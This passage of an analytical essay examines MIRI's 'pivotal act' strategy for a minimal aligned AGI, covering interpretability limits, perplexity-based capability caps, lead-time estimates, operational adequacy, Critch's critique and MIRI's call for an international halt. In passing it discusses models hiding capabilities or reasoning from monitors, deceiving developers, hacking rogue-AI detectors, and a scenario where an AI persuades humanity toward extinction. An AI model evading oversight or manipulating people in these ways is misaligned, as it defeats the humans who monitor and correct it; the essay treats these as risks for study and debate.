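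This is reassuring only while the models stay weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Weakness is also hard to prove. In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because other evidence indicated that it couldn't automate research. But METR found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, but the sample was too small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

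Developers can also try to remove a particular capability, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data. But if Yudkowsky is right that abilities do not stay narrow, a model that is good at programming might still be able to work out many attacks.

To restrict what an AGI thinks about, developers have to see what it is thinking about. MIRI's condition 7b covers this by requiring developers to understand what each part of the system is doing. It also requires them to state and check every basic assumption behind their explanation of why the system is safe and effective, and to avoid any change that would leave them unable to explain this.

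Research on current models has moved away from such complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work and now gives more attention to research that could help safety within 18 months. Smith and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Partial methods don't meet condition 7b, but they may still catch a great deal of bad behaviour, and they are increasingly needed because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

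OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a way to measure capability as a whole. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it in shared safety standards. If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + … + log p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

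Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives half of the correct pieces of text a probability of 1/4 and the other half 1/16 has a perplexity of 8.

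In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees problems with perplexity. He notes that it covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The omission is large, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

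Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. He compared 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted their scores on a general capability index from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, since companies would put more effort into methods that raise capability without lowering perplexity. Companies could also game the cap. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is.

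Such a cap could provide more time, but developers could not use it alone to work out how to build a minimal AGI. They would need to know which abilities a system will have at a given perplexity, including whether it can carry out the act and whether it can deceive them. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's figures by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

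## Who may carry out the act, and whether there is time

Under MIRI's plan, a careful project has to finish a minimal aligned AGI before a careless one destroys the world. Yudkowsky's 2017 Arbital article *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. He estimates that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

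If the corner-cutting project needs T years, the careful one needs at least this much more:

extra time = min(0.5 × T, 2 years)

If the rival needs two years, the careful project takes one extra year, or three in total. If the rival needs four years, the careful project takes two extra years, or six in total. If the rival needs six years, 50% would be three extra years, but the two-year limit applies, so the total is eight. A careful project that starts at the same time as its rival loses in all three cases, so it needs a head start of one, two and two years respectively, plus time to carry out the act.

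Yudkowsky supports the proposition mostly with examples from engineering. NASA has written almost entirely bug-free code for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. He says most of the cost of a rocket goes into making sure it does not explode. But these examples are about cost rather than time, and a well-funded project could do some of its safety work in parallel. Some alignment work also makes a system more useful, so a rival that skimped on safety would do that part too.

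The delays he expects inside an AGI project are harder to avoid. Programmers would ask the AGI what it expected to happen after each major step, while colleagues slowed it down to inspect its thinking. After a surprising result, they would stop and look for the cause instead of trying patches until the system ran again. Hiring more people would not shorten these delays much.

Leads in AI today look much shorter than one or two years. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. People can use closed models only through the developer's service. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones. By Yudkowsky's formula, a four-month lead is enough only if the rival needs eight months or less.

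This is only a rough guide. The gap between open and closed models does not measure the leading company's lead over its nearest closed rival, which may be much smaller. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, and a gap of a few months on a benchmark may not correspond to an equal gap in progress toward AGI.

### What MIRI meant by an adequate project

Condition 7a of MIRI's 2017 account requires the leading project to be "operationally adequate" as well as far enough ahead. Yudkowsky explained the term that November in a document that MIRI did not publish until May 2022. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, sets out six requirements:

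| Requirement | What Yudkowsky counted as adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board lets technical leaders prepare to erase the disks in case it ever decides to publish the AGI. |
| Closed research | Everyone agrees to keep the work secret, and staff learn only what they need to know. |
| Security | Even a major government could not quietly steal the work without an unusual effort. Guards watch the servers, which have no outside connection. |
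| Commitment to the common good | The long-run goal is something like coherent extrapolated volition. Until then, the project's first priority is not to harm humanity. |
| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent new safety measures has the authority to impose them. The project aims for the minimal AGI that can stop the next project from destroying the world. |
| Resources | The project can work two years ahead of everyone else. |

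Elsewhere in the document he asks for a lead of at least one year. In the scenario he thought most likely, the project spends a year or more with an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough for even a minimal act. During that time, anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards and destroy the world. Even if only the main ideas leaked, he thought others might build an unaligned AGI with 10% as much labour. So a project whose rivals are six months from AGI may need much more than the three months the formula gives, and a long lead helps little if someone can steal the work.

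A project has to meet all six requirements at once. A project with strict security becomes lax if it merges with a lax one. MIRI said in 2017 that it did not believe any existing project met all the requirements, though it saw various ways for projects to do so. Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind was closer than OpenAI, but that neither had anything like the right alignment mindset.

He considered that mindset the hardest requirement because people who lack it cannot tell who has it. He wrote that a project's way of acquiring it "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", who was then MIRI's executive director, though he made a partial exception for Paul Christiano. Even if he was right about how rare the mindset was, a board or government would have to take his word for whether a project met the requirement, which is a poor basis for handing anyone this much power.

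### The temptation to misuse an obedient AGI

Arbital's page on task-directed AGI concedes that the design creates a moral hazard. People are tempted to misuse a Sovereign mainly while building it, but a task-directed AGI keeps obeying its users, so the temptation lasts as long as they use it. Users who ordered it to disable rival AI projects could later order it to disable an opposition party.

Keeping the AGI minimal makes this problem worse. Yudkowsky expected the first task-directed AGI to be far weaker than a superintelligence and unable to defend against one. Its operators would therefore have to watch every other AGI project closely and stop any that became dangerous. In practice, this would give them a veto over all advanced uses of AI, including uploading people, enhancing human intelligence and eventually building a Sovereign. If they decided that uploaded people had no civil rights,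 nobody could overrule them. Yudkowsky thought a universe in which 99.9% of sapient beings had no rights could plausibly be much worse than one an unaligned AI had filled with paperclips.

A more powerful AGI might be able to protect the world while leaving other projects more freedom, but it would be harder to align. If developers ask less of the AGI, they have to rely more on the people who control it. Yudkowsky did not want to give that control to Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin or the United Nations Security Council, which leaves few candidates that most of the world would recognise as legitimate.

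### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) considers plans in which one AGI developer forces all the others to stop by hacking their computers, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns against them or threatening them. The developer would have to hire people who accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with the developer, and as its team grew, the members would begin to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

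Competitors would probably hear of the plan from former employees. These competitors would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to reach AGI first. In a later post, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to be nervous too, since an employee willing to attack other companies for the greater good might also turn an AGI against their own company.

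Critch agrees that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and that one safe AGI will not prevent this if the world lets other projects continue. But he does not agree that the first developer must therefore stop them itself. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He would even like humanity to have ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers are not the ones planning to build them.

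Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes a "pivotal process" as an alternative to a pivotal act. His example is a much more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. He thinks a process is safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and easier because it alarms fewer people. But he does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination.

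Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and wrote that "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague". Other commenters pointed out that software that could recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack, and that a false alarm could mean attacking another country's territory.

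These are serious problems for the pulse emitters, but they do not refute the general idea. A country has less to fear from a treaty it helped write than from a company's secret plan, even if both involve the same force.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can persuade governments. One commenter wrote that most people who favour pivotal acts already accept the drawbacks Critch describes, but are more pessimistic about convincing institutions such as the United Nations. Another suggested that technical and political ability can partly substitute for each other, and Critch welcomed this. If that suggestion is right, how capable a minimal AGI must be depends on politics. Governments that have already agreed to a ban might need an AGI only to help detect violations, whereas a developer acting alone might need one that can disable every rival by force.

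Defenders of pivotal acts also worry about stigma. One of them complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who took AGI risk seriously had avoided the subject for years. Many of them believed that several groups would deploy AGI and that at least one would destroy the world, yet did not ask how an early group could stop the others. If people are ashamed to raise the option, they cannot compare it properly with the alternatives. But Critch's arguments are mostly about companies that plan such an act, and people can discuss one openly without working for such a company.

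The LessWrong critic who compared AI safety to a nuclear power plant doubts that a deliberate turning point is necessary. In the critic's view, aligned systems may perform better and alignment research may help developers design more competitive ones, so commercial incentives could push developers towards safety. The critic does not claim that these incentives are enough, but thinks many such forces together might make the world safe without any single event that looked important at the time. A defender of pivotal acts replied that AGI is a new kind of event, and that we cannot use a general rule about complex systems to determine whether it is an exception. The power plant comparison also has a weakness, because careful AI companies cannot add layers of protection to a careless competitor the way a plant's operators can add them to the whole plant.

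There is little direct evidence for Critch's claim about racing. Wei Dai argues that MIRI's earlier plan to build a Sovereign predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail to build any powerful AI. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky's public warnings about superintelligence are more likely to have sped up the race than MIRI's intention to build one.

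### Would the act buy enough time?

Even a successful act might not give people long enough to solve the alignment problem. Like Barten, Wei Dai thinks people would replace any GPUs that an AGI burned. He appears to know which act Yudkowsky really had in mind, and thinks it "has similar problems", though he was unsure whether he was free to say what it was.

Byrnes gives another reason to expect only a delay. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he says he expects superintelligence to need good ideas more than large amounts of computing power. If he is right, a ban on hardware would become less effective as research continued, because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily stop people from having ideas. He understands Yudkowsky's current view to be that people can gain "maybe up to an extra decade or two" and will then need a different plan.

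One of Critch's commenters asked why the first safe AGI would have to stop later ones. It could instead help people make vaccines, deter attackers and settle conflicts while its developer's influence grew peacefully, which would be much less aggressive than a pivotal act. But the commenter later acknowledged that a less cautious project might overtake the safe one. A minimal AGI would be especially poor at this kind of defence, because its developers would have deliberately left out many of the abilities a superintelligent attacker would have.

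Thomas Cederborg argues that the time pressure could also be internal. In one of his scenarios, an AI permanently shuts down every competing project with the approval of the UN Security Council. The world's voters may then choose the goal for a Sovereign, but for internal reasons they have to choose quickly. One proposed goal is to rescale everyone's preferences to have the same variance and then maximise their sum. It has a flaw that is obvious once explained, but nobody has noticed it. If the voters choose this goal, the resulting AI makes everyone's life very pleasant while gradually persuading them to live shorter lives and let humanity die out over a few dozen generations. A safeguard that could veto this outcome fails to do so.

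The scenario assumes the internal pressure, so it is not evidence of how likely such pressure is. The pressure could arise if the people in charge split into factions and each feared that another would act first. Cederborg concludes that researchers should start comparing possible goals now, even if they expect a pivotal act to give them more time later.

He first claimed in his post's title that a pivotal act might not buy much time. A reader objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time is by definition not pivotal. Another pointed out that Arbital counts its example of fifty uploaded researchers as pivotal even though they might fail. The second reader was right about the definition, but anyone who plans such an act still has to estimate how much time it will buy.

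### Did MIRI plan to do this itself?

Wei Dai originally wrote that MIRI had planned to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". He changed the phrase to "world-altering" after an argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher.

Habryka objected that there is an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising people who will build a superintelligence anyway on what to do with it. He regards Arbital's pages on pivotal acts and task-directed AGI as such advice. Taylor replied that MIRI was at the very least encouraging others to think seriously about using an aligned AI to take over the world. She recalled discussions at MIRI about acts such as melting all GPUs. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told that the act had to be much bigger. But she did not claim to know whether MIRI meant to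 build the AI itself, and said it was unclear how much influence MIRI thought it had.

The evidence is stronger for the earlier plan. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a friendly AI and added, "'Someone' is us". MIRI worded its 2013 bylaws more cautiously, stating that it would build a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". Wei Dai believes that a version of the plan with a task-directed AGI lasted for some time after that, and guesses that Yudkowsky was keener than his colleagues to be personally involved in building one.

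For the minimal aligned AGI of 2017, the public record fits Habryka's account better, including Bensinger's statement that MIRI was not an AGI shop. However, MIRI kept most of its research confidential for several years starting in 2018, and Habryka said he could not confidently rule out such a plan.

Wei Dai's objection that a small team would miss hidden safety problems applies to anyone who attempts a pivotal act. He points out that cryptographers have published security proofs for widely used systems and found years later that an assumption was wrong, even though the whole research community was free to look for errors. One commenter replied that they would probably want a team to go ahead, even by burning all GPUs, if it had a real solution, had checked everything repeatedly and had found a sane and moral way to govern the result. Wei Dai asked whether anyone had written down what that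 process would be, and the commenter did not name one.

### MIRI's case for an international halt

By 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves, according to Bensinger's comments on Yudkowsky's document about adequate projects. MIRI now campaigns for governments to stop the race. Its 2025 essay *The Problem*, written mainly by Bensinger, calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to align it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response soon.

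The essay rejects the idea that the "right" people should build superintelligence before the "wrong" people do. In principle, a minimal AGI would be much less capable than a superintelligence. But MIRI expects systems as general as humans to lead quickly to superintelligence, so developers would have little time to use a minimal AGI safely.

As a first step, MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" by identifying the developers, tracking the hardware, restricting advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and agreeing on who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes the off switch will win support sooner than a full ban, because governments could also use it in smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading misinformation during an epidemic. Action by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough.

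Habryka calls the ban a pivotal act. It is also close to Critch's pivotal process, since many governments would each carry out part of it. MIRI therefore has to answer the questions Yudkowsky once put to Critch, especially what to do about a country that refuses to join. The ban also tests the claim in *AGI Ruin* that people would already have stopped the other projects if they could without AI. MIRI seems to be betting that people can stop them without AI once enough people understand the danger.

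Habryka says that after the ban, MIRI might want a programme to enhance human intelligence. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because most of today's geniuses do not work on alignment and, in his view, they have done more to advance unsafe AI than alignment. More geniuses would speed up both kinds of research, and the world would reach the same result sooner. A ban that stopped AI development would weaken this objection, since the new researchers could study alignment without competitors racing ahead. But a ban of a decade or two would probably end too soon for anyone enhanced before birth to contribute much.
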